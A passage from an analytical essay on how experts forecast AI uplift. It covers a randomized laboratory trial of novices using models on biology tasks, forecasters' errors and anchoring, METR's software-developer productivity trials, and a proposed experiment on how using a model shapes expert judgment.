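The last row represents the four people with models and the five in the internet group who completed the whole core. Two more completions would have put the model group ahead. With numbers this small, the result depends heavily on which individuals happened to succeed at several tasks. More people completed individual tasks. About 14 people with models produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, compared with about nine and 14 in the internet group.

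Because the overall result was uninformative, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). AI access therefore more likely helped than not, but a very large effect is unlikely.

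The people with models also got further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's own summary counts 17 steps, with the model group ahead on 16. Because the steps come in sequence, a group that gets more people through the first step will tend to stay ahead on the next few, so these results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be. A separate analysis that accounted for this order put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. On the cell task, the model group succeeded about six days sooner.

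The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would presumably welcome a finding of little uplift. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it, and registered their main outcome measure before the trial began.

### What 77 people had forecast

Active Site had approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, before the results were known. Parry and colleagues at the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The table gives their median answers and the rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

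| Who | Internet only | With models | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups, so every group expected at least three times as many people with models to succeed as actually did. The designers, who had run pilot tests and consulted experts, were as far off as the virologists.

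The experts' overestimate in this trial is hard to square with the idea that experts always underrate AI because they remember its mistakes. Version lag can't have mattered much, because the question was about models already on sale. If memories of bad answers had dominated these forecasts, the median respondent would probably have predicted little help. Respondents to the earlier survey about the virology milestone made the opposite error, but they were mainly different people and were asked about a test score. Someone could, without contradiction, underrate how well a model answers questions and overrate how much a beginner can do with the answers.

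### Separating AI from the difficulty of the work

A forecast for beginners with models can be too high because the forecaster overrates the beginners or because the forecaster overrates what the models add. In percentage points,

error with models = error without models + error in the expected gain

The median forecaster's error was 21.8, of which 5.4 concerned how well beginners would do without AI and 16.4, or about three-quarters, concerned AI. The superforecasters judged the unaided beginners almost correctly, so 9.4 of their 10.8 error concerned AI and only 1.4 concerned the beginners. The virologists' error was 34.8, of which 23.4, or two-thirds, concerned how well beginners would do without AI and 11.4 concerned AI. These figures come from subtracting one group median from another, so they are only a rough guide to what any individual believed.

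The virologists' forecasts look much more accurate in proportional terms. They expected models to multiply success by 1.33, and the pooled estimate was 1.32. The virologists were furthest off about the laboratory, but they may have been the closest on how much AI would help. This may be luck, since there were only 17 of them, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups in the comparisons they tested.

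The virologists' answers are also compatible with anchoring. Suppose a virologist remembered a chatbot's poor advice and expected models to add little, but thought that three in ten beginners could manage the work from the internet alone. That virologist would still have predicted far too much success with models. A low opinion of AI could therefore be missed by looking only at the 40%, which includes the success expected without AI.

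How badly the forecasts failed also depends on the measure. The published counts imply a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points for the effect of having models, which excludes the median forecaster's 15 and, narrowly, the superforecasters' 8. But the pooled interval for the ratio of completion rates with and without models runs up to 2.35, which just includes the 2.3 implied by the overall medians. Both results can hold because doubling a low completion rate adds few percentage points. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many beginners with models would finish, and probably wrong about how many times likelier models would make them to finish.

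The trial was also less able to detect such an effect than its designers had planned. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting the difference they expected, but so few people succeeded that Hong and colleagues calculate the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Going from 12% to 27% multiplies the odds by 2.7, so even if the forecasters had been right about that multiple, the trial could easily have missed it.

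### Why experts might have expected too much

Forecasters may have expected too much because they started from the test scores. By August 2025, o3 was known to have beaten most virologists on the VCT, and forecasters who started from that result may have adjusted too little for the difficulty of bench work. That would also be anchoring, but on a high score rather than on memories of a model's failures.

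The error may also have had little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments. Researchers usually run a trial because they think the treatment might work, so a forecaster who hears about a large trial may reasonably take it as some evidence that the treatment works.

More than half of the internet group kept their cells alive to the required standard, far more than the designers had expected, even though biologists often describe this as a skill that people learn from a mentor. Assembling the DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected. An expert who underrated beginners at keeping cells alive but overrated them at the other two tasks could still have been too optimistic about all three together, because one hard step is enough to stop most people.

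Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose new ones. The cell results fit these estimates fairly well. The low completion rate for the core tasks does not refute them, since some failures came from choosing the wrong materials rather than from poor manual skill. But basic manual skill was clearly not enough for most people to complete the whole sequence in eight weeks.

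### Good answers and unfinished experiments

Models that beat virologists on a written test gave beginners little help. Hong and colleagues' first explanation is that experts write the test questions, whereas a beginner has to describe the problem unaided. Beginners may also fail to recognise a bad answer or not know what to ask next. Trained scientists are better at both, so the same model might help them much more.

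Some of what the participants needed was also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like or how to make a careful movement. The models also gave wrong advice, especially about assembling the DNA, often proposing incorrect sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, the group with models came to find them less helpful.

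A later reanalysis suggests that wrong advice mattered more than the original figures implied. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports work by SecureBio and RAND on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models. The analysis focused on choosing the right pieces and a suitable method, a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill.

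Bench work was a serious obstacle in the trial, but less of one than it appeared from the original data. In those data, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, and 12 of the 56, or 21%, succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks, they found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them, or 41%, succeeded.

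If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task, twice the actual number. If completions of the whole core had also doubled, the model group would have reached about 10%. This calculation is generous, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and some of the others might have ignored good advice. Still, it shows that better advice could close a large part of the gap without any improvement in manual skill.

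Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. An expert who took the trial as proof that manual skill is the barrier would therefore expect too little from newer models. The problem is not solved, though. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models using 149 changes that scientists had made to published methods during real experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. These models still missed much of what was needed to adapt a method to a new experiment, which is routine work for a biologist.

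### Did the participants use the models well?

The obvious objection to the trial is that beginners got less help from the models than they could have. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Some hardly used the models at all. Participants also had only four hours of general training, and a determined attacker could get much more practice.

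Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, takes this possibility seriously in an essay for METR. A trial like this measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. Users may need months to learn what a new model is good for, and other companies may need months to build useful tools around it. If so, the trial could understate what the same models would eventually make possible. Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study supports this view, since the best model working alone usually outscored the novices using models.

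If poor use of the AI was the main problem, we would expect the heaviest users to do best. Hong and colleagues checked this on the cell task, the only one with enough successes to analyze, and found no clear relationship between success and either the amount of use or the number of images uploaded. But the odds of success were 1.39 times as high for a given increase in use, with a wide interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit remains possible. The amount of use is also a poor measure of skill, because someone who asks one good question may need fewer words than someone who is confused.

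The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a different pattern. In the institute's internal laboratory studies, beginners with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. This is some evidence that practice with models matters, but the people who interacted more may simply have been more determined. The institute did not give success rates for a comparison group, so the published results do not show how much of the success was uplift from the model.

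The trial could also overstate what a beginner would achieve outside it. The participants had a working laboratory, the necessary materials and an easier version of the DNA task, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Both groups had these advantages, so the effect on their success rates is more obvious than the effect on the difference between the groups. An attacker who had to obtain equipment and plan everything alone might need more help from a model, or might fail because of problems that no model could fix.

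### Other evidence from laboratories

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the Los Alamos pilot, which had produced more favourable results with an older model. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a standard three-day procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with o1 and three with only the internet, but a chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for only three and two of them, respectively.

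This result could reflect uplift or chance. If o1 had made no difference, a first-attempt split at least that favourable to the model group would occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* acknowledges that the procedure may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the groups. In the larger trial, the core sequence was so hard that hardly anyone finished it. A trial is most informative when the task is neither too easy nor too hard, but its designers, like forecasters, have to guess the difficulty beforehand.

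The pilot also revealed the kind of flaw that people remember. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and look through a camera, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Someone who took part only in the early sessions could have remembered the flaw accurately but misjudged the model that the final volunteers used.

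Models have also been shown to help people more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. UK AISI found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio exaggerates the change in probability when success is common. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% succeeded with models, or 2.7 times the share. Even that would be a much larger gain than anyone has demonstrated in laboratory work, where people can make further mistakes carrying out each written step.

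Models can help with laboratory work in ways that a trial of beginners doesn't measure. OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a collaboration with a biosecurity start-up, Red Queen Bio, to have GPT-5 improve the efficiency of a laboratory method over several rounds of experiments. This is evidence that a model can contribute useful ideas when the experiments are done competently, but it doesn't show much about whether a beginner could carry them out, so an expert forecasting uplift for beginners should give it little weight.

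### What the forecasters changed

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The institute asked them how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

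A small revision is defensible because the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and most people who might cause either are not beginners with a chatbot. The trial also used models that would be three years old by 2028. Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, and eight made no change. That group included ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, but no virologists.

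The forecasters thought a different result would matter. They gave a median risk of 0.7% if a repeat with 2026 models found 25% success with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the beginners with models succeeded. They therefore treated practical success as a warning, but did not expect it to translate directly into outbreaks, since five times as much success in the laboratory roughly doubled their estimated risk.

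### Whether 5% became the new anchor

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what percentage of people with models would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial. The median answer was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Most forecasters had rightly lowered their predictions after seeing the 2025 result, but they may have lowered them too far.

The forecast for 2026 is only 1.8 points above the rate with 2025 models and about the same as the rate with no models. It is also lower than the rate the pooled estimate implies for 2025, which is almost 9% (1.32 times the internet group's 6.6%) before allowing for any improvement in AI. The forecasters seem to have stayed close to the raw figure of 5.2%, even though it came from four people and has a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%.

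The forecasters' agreement is also suspicious. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, that difference is about one person, much less than the variation one would expect from chance alone if the same trial were run twice. Forecasters who had disagreed widely about the first trial gave nearly the same forecast for models that most of them could not yet have tried.

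The forecasts look like anchoring, but a reasonable person could have arrived at 7% without it. Four successes in 77 was the best evidence anyone had, and a careful forecaster would start from it. Seeing one another's answers would have drawn the forecasts together even if nobody was anchored. Forecasters who believed manual skill was the main obstacle would also have expected better models to make little difference, and SecureBio and RAND did not publish their evidence against that belief until November 2026.

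A future survey could separate these explanations by giving every forecaster the full results and varying only which figure came first. Half would first read that 5.2% had succeeded with models, and the other half would first read that models had probably made success about 1.3 times as likely. Since both groups would have the same information, a large difference in their forecasts for the next trial would be good evidence of anchoring.

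Only a repeat of the trial can show whether 7% was too low, and nobody appears to have published one by early December 2026. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the work. In the METR essay, Righetti calls for such trials about every six months, and puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million, with four people working on it for more than a year. Four leading models came out while that trial was running. Righetti adds that most of the costs are fixed, that it is easy to test another model once participants have been recruited, and that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

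Even a repeat trial of the same size might be inconclusive. Among 77 people, a true rate of 7% would produce five or six successes and a true rate of 11% would produce eight or nine, a difference that chance could easily hide. A jump to 25%, or about 19 people, would be much harder to miss, and would show that the forecasters, who expected too much of the 2025 models, had expected too little of their successors.

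## Whether using a model first improves a judgment

The forecasters who settled on 7% were judging models that most of them could not yet have tried. One remedy is to have experts use a current model before they give an estimate, either in their daily work or in a session that the survey's organisers arrange. This probably helps sometimes, but people can use AI for weeks and still misjudge how much it helps them. In one trial, developers were wrong about whether it helped at all.

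### What an afternoon with a model can teach

Many experts who haven't used a model can judge it only by hearsay. None of the virologists SecureBio asked, for instance, were using language models at work. A virologist who gives a model a real problem from their own laboratory can see whether its answer includes what a good colleague would notice, which is hard to tell from a test score. Specialists are also the most likely to spot a wrong answer.

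Superforecasters lack that advantage in biology. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were often wrong even when completely confident, so a generalist who tries a model on virology may mainly learn how fluent it is rather than whether its answers are correct.

An expert also sees few answers in an afternoon. Suppose the expert asks each model from the clock example ten independent questions, and the older model is right 60% of the time and the newer one 90%. The older model will do at least as well as the newer one only about 8% of the time, so the expert can usually detect a difference that large in a short session. If the newer model is right only 70% of the time, the older one will do at least as well about 40% of the time, and the session is nearly useless for comparing them.

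Short sessions also tend to produce a memorable failure. The chance that the better model makes at least one mistake in ten answers is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

so most experts who test it will see it fail, and some will remember the failure better than the correct answers.

What an expert learns from trying a model also depends on the questions they ask. Almost any recent model will impress an expert who asks textbook questions and disappoint one who asks about the unsolved problem at the centre of their research. Neither expert learns much about how well the model would answer a beginner's questions. Asking more questions would not help if the model refuses to answer them or is a year out of date.

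### Losing trust after seeing a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran the best-known experiments on this in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five studies, the task was to predict either how well business students would do, using their application data, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Each participant first saw how well a statistical algorithm did at the task, how well a human did, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's later forecasts or the human's.

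People who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. In the airline task, the humans' error was nearly twice the algorithm's. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

That fits the expert who dismisses chatbots after seeing one invented reference. But the participants only had to decide whether to rely on a fixed formula for the next forecast, not predict how good a later, better algorithm would be. An expert could lose trust in this year's model and still expect a lot from next year's.

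Later experiments narrowed the finding. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, so people may not start with a general dislike of algorithms. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, but not once they had become familiar with an adviser's errors. When people were shown that the adviser could learn, this offset the effect of familiarity. This is a reason for a survey about future AI to give experts two generations of a model on the same questions, so that they see the improvement as well as the mistakes.

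### Eight weeks of use in the laboratory

Active Site's trial provides evidence from biology, with much longer exposure to models. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Hong and colleagues surveyed both groups in weeks 2 and 8. The people with models came to believe less strongly that the models were helping them, while the people with only the internet came to believe more strongly that models would have helped. However, the caption to the published chart describes the answers as participants' predictions of their own success, speed and number of attempts, so part of the change may reflect confidence in the work itself.

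The two groups were judging the same thing. Near the start they had rated the usefulness of language models about equally (4.0 out of 5 in the internet group and 3.8 in the model group), and random assignment should have made them similar in other ways. On average, the help that the model group received should therefore equal the help that the internet group missed. The groups' answers moved in opposite directions, so if they were about equal in week 2, one group must have moved away from the truth. Alternatively, the model group may have started with a higher opinion and the groups converged. The trial's estimate of how much models helped is too uncertain to show which group ended up closer to the truth.

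General frustration does not seem to explain the users' loss of confidence in the models. Their average frustration rating fell from 5.1 in week 1 to 4.1 in week 8, while the internet group's fell from 5.1 to 4.5. Hong and colleagues concluded that the loss of confidence reflected the models' limitations. This is plausible because the models gave a lot of wrong advice about assembling the DNA, so the users' disappointment was at least partly justified.

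The people without models had nothing to check their expectations against. They had spent eight weeks on tasks they mostly failed, and could easily have imagined that a model would have let them succeed. An expert who knows AI only from the news is in a similar position.

The models also improved during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, yet the users' opinion still fell. They had probably already made up their minds based on older models, so the exit survey mostly reflected their opinion of those models rather than the latest ones.

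Neither heavier use during the trial nor earlier experience with language models predicted success at keeping cells alive. Among participants with access to models, each additional standard deviation of prior experience was associated with 0.78 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.31. These figures measure success in the lab, and someone who failed there could still be a good judge of the models. But they give organisers who want well-informed experts no reason to look for the heaviest users.

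### Developers who thought they were faster

A trial with software developers shows more clearly who was right. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 real tasks for METR, averaging two hours each. The tasks came from large open-source projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

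Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict the result. These outsiders read a detailed description of the trial, including how much experience the developers had with AI, and could earn money for accurate predictions. The last column of the table applies each percentage to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| Source | Change in time with AI | One-hour task |
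|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning specialists' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers' opinion moved by 4 percentage points when it needed to move by 43, which gives a k of about 0.09 in the anchoring formula. A value this low doesn't necessarily mean they were extremely attached to their prior belief, because the formula assumes that people have some way of finding out the correct value, and these developers hardly did. They did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

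The developers in METR's study also could not have worked out from their own records, however careful, whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down. METR's 95% interval for the effect, using all 246 tasks, was from 2% to 39% more time. One developer's tasks were about a sixteenth of the data, and precision improves with the square root of the amount of data, so an interval based on one developer would be about four times as wide. Centred on the same average, it would run from roughly 36% less time to 120% more.

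The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they could not tell whether AI had made a task longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

The developers had also seen many mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to its code. Seeing errors was therefore not enough to make them underrate the tool. They may differ from the laboratory participants in the feedback they got. A beginner whose cells died, or whose DNA came back from sequencing with errors, knew that something had failed. A developer who spent 20 minutes repairing the AI's code had a finished task and no obvious sign of lost time. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for speed.

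The developers' forecasts were still closer to the result than the outsiders', whose errors were 57 or 58 points. This is modest evidence that first-hand knowledge helps, although the developers knew the projects as well as the tools. General expertise in AI doesn't seem to have helped, since the machine learning specialists and the economists gave almost the same forecast.

AI also slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well, and they said their experience made it hard for AI to help them. A virologist who tries a model on a familiar problem may likewise gain very little, and correctly say so, while a beginner with the same problem gains a lot. The virologist could then underestimate how much the model helps beginners. Overestimating is possible too, because virologists can often get more out of a model than beginners can.

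Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. The developers in their trial worked on large, mature projects with strict standards, and AI might speed people up considerably on small new ones. The trial found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but some skills may take much longer to learn. In a reply reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, apparently one of the trial's researchers accepts that the trial provides little evidence about what people learn over hundreds of hours. The researcher adds that very experienced users may have become worse at working without AI. That would make AI look more helpful in a trial even if it were no better.

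### Newer tools and more enthusiastic users

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time those ten took by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimates a cut of 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

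The data were weak largely because of what developers had come to believe about AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without it, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose that a developer's tasks are all equally long, and that AI halves the time for one in five and makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 10%, but a trial will show no saving if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up.

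So the developers' optimism may have become more accurate even if they learned nothing. Someone who believed in early 2025 that AI saved them 20% of their time was probably wrong, but could have held the same belief a year later and been about right. An accurate opinion of a current model is therefore poor evidence that the person can judge models well, because the models may have improved until the opinion became true.

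Self-reported gains had risen much further by then. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. METR prefers to measure value because people with AI often take on extra tasks that are quick to do but not worth much. People who used AI more reported larger gains in value, but that could be because people who gain more from AI use it more.

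There are reasons to doubt these reports. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the trial studied different people and measured speed rather than value. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

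METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they corrected their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected or may do work that AI helps with less. If the first explanation is right, an expert preparing for an elicitation might learn more from an hour of reading about how users misjudge AI than from another hour of using it.

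All of these software users seem to have overestimated how much AI helped them, whereas anchoring on a model's flaws would lead to underestimates. Using a model can evidently shift opinion either way, perhaps depending on whether its failures or successes are easier to notice. Software is also an unusually favourable field for AI, and a developer judging their own speed has a different task from a biologist judging what a stranger could do. The trials show that people can use a model and still be wrong about the direction of its effect, but they don't show which mistake a biologist would make.

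### An experiment on the experts themselves

Researchers could test how exposure to a model affects judgments of uplift by assigning exposure at random and comparing the resulting forecasts with the results of a trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot was designed to measure performance, but a similar study could also ask both groups what people would achieve on the task with a third, still newer model. Any gap between their answers would measure how much the model they used had influenced them.

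A version for biologists could vary three features of a session on harmless laboratory problems.

| What varies at random | What a gap in the forecasts would suggest |
|---|---|
| An older or a newer model | Anchoring on the model the expert used |
| Refusals on or off | Mistaking a company's policy for a lack of ability |
| The expert's own questions or a set drawn at random from a test | Generalising from unusually easy or hard questions |

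These choices make eight groups. After the session, every expert would read the same description of the model to be used in an upcoming laboratory trial, including its test scores and the fact that it would run without refusals. They would then forecast what share of beginners would succeed with the model and what share with only the internet. A ninth group would read the description without having a session, which would show whether the session adds anything to the description.

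The researchers should also ask each expert to estimate how the session's model would score on a standard test. An expert who gets this wrong has misjudged the present model. If the estimate is right but the expert forecasts too little success with the newer model, the expert either hasn't adjusted far enough or has some other reason to doubt that better answers help beginners. Asking about the internet-only group would help distinguish these two explanations, as it did for the virologists' forecasts of Active Site's trial.

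The experiment would need more experts than these surveys usually attract, but perhaps not many more. Each comparison in the table sets half of the experts in the eight groups against the other half. If individual forecasts typically vary by about 20 percentage points (one standard deviation), then detecting a gap of 10 points with 80% power takes

n ≈ (2 × 20 × 2.8 ÷ 10)² ≈ 125

where 2.8 is the usual multiplier for that power and a 5% significance level. Asking for a forecast before the session as well would help, because the researchers could then allow for each person's initial optimism. If the two forecasts had a correlation of 0.7, the number would fall to about 64. The drawback is that people who have already written down one figure may be reluctant to change it, which is another kind of anchoring.

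Experts should also work alone until they finish, because the kind of convergence Parry and colleagues saw among their respondents would hide the differences the researchers were looking for.

Scoring the forecasts is harder than comparing them. If the trial found that almost no beginners succeeded, the most pessimistic experts would score best, and using an old, error-prone model first would seem to have improved their judgment. Researchers can't use one result to tell good judgment from a bias that happened to match the outcome, so they would need forecasts about several tasks of different difficulty, and preferably about more than one trial. With Active Site's five tasks and two groups, for example, each expert could forecast ten success rates. Those rates would not be independent, since the same people attempted every task, but experts who were merely pessimistic would do badly on the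 easier tasks.

All this would be cheapest to run alongside a laboratory trial that is going ahead anyway. In the essay for METR, Righetti describes predictions registered in advance as a very useful reference point for interpreting such a trial. Most of the extra work would be in recruiting the experts and supervising their sessions. The organisers would also have to choose the models early, and a model that is new when they design the sessions may be a generation old by the time the beginners finish.

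## How fast forecasters moved as new models appeared

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a survey that questions the same people more than once, so it records what they expected before a model came out and what they said afterwards. The institute has also scored part of an older tournament, which shows how far off forecasters were before most of them had used a chatbot.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

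According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the tournament between June and October 2022. They forecast outcomes ranging from test scores to human extinction, and the organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities that participants had given to results that AI later achieved.

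| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

It makes more sense to count the four results as one large mistake, because a person who underrates the general pace of AI will be wrong on all four questions. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of the whole set, and the experts' figures a 1-in-500 chance.

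The participants expected too much of climate technology, so caution about technology in general doesn't explain why they underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the experts' better record on AI may owe more to optimism than to knowledge.

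Memories of bad chatbot answers can't explain much of it either, because the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and few participants would have used a language model much. They could have anchored on published test scores, but that differs from remembering a reference that a chatbot made up.

### The same people, nine months apart

The institute's newer project began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys, which the institute calls waves.

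The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first. Respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

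These changes seem small given how much AI improved over the nine months, but they could be reasonable if the panelists had already expected that progress. A consistent forecaster who expects to give a higher number next year should give it now. A series of revisions in the same direction would suggest that people are adjusting too little, but so far there has been only one revision on this question.

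The averages also obscure how much individual answers changed. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. People who were stuck on their original number wouldn't have moved that much. Some of the movement is presumably noise, since few people can remember exactly what they meant by an answer of 7.5 nine months earlier.

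### Near-term questions

Short-range questions are a better test because the forecasts can soon be checked. The eighth wave also asked for the longest software task, measured in human working time, that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. (The time horizons discussed earlier used a 50% success rate, so they are longer.) The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

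Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the 255 days left in the year implies a doubling time of about 216 days, or seven months. That was METR's old estimate. Its estimate for the period since 2023 was about 130 days, and if the 80% figure grows at the same rate, then

1.5 × 2^(255/129) ≈ 5.9 hours

The starting figure was current when the survey was run, so version lag explains almost none of the gap between 3.4 and 5.9. The respondents seem to have assumed growth that was too slow, as Cotra did in January with equally recent information. The Mythos result may have been too high by chance, but growth from that result at the median expert's rate would reach about 6.6 hours by the end of December.

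The longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert thought models would manage eight-hour tasks, again at 80% success, by 2030. Even with a seven-month doubling time, task length would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by September 2027. Holding both median views means believing that task length will double every seven months until December 2026 and then take at least 29 months to double again. There could be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power, but it is odd for one to begin just as the near-term forecast period ends. Many respondents probably extrapolated the trend for the first question and relied on intuition for the second.

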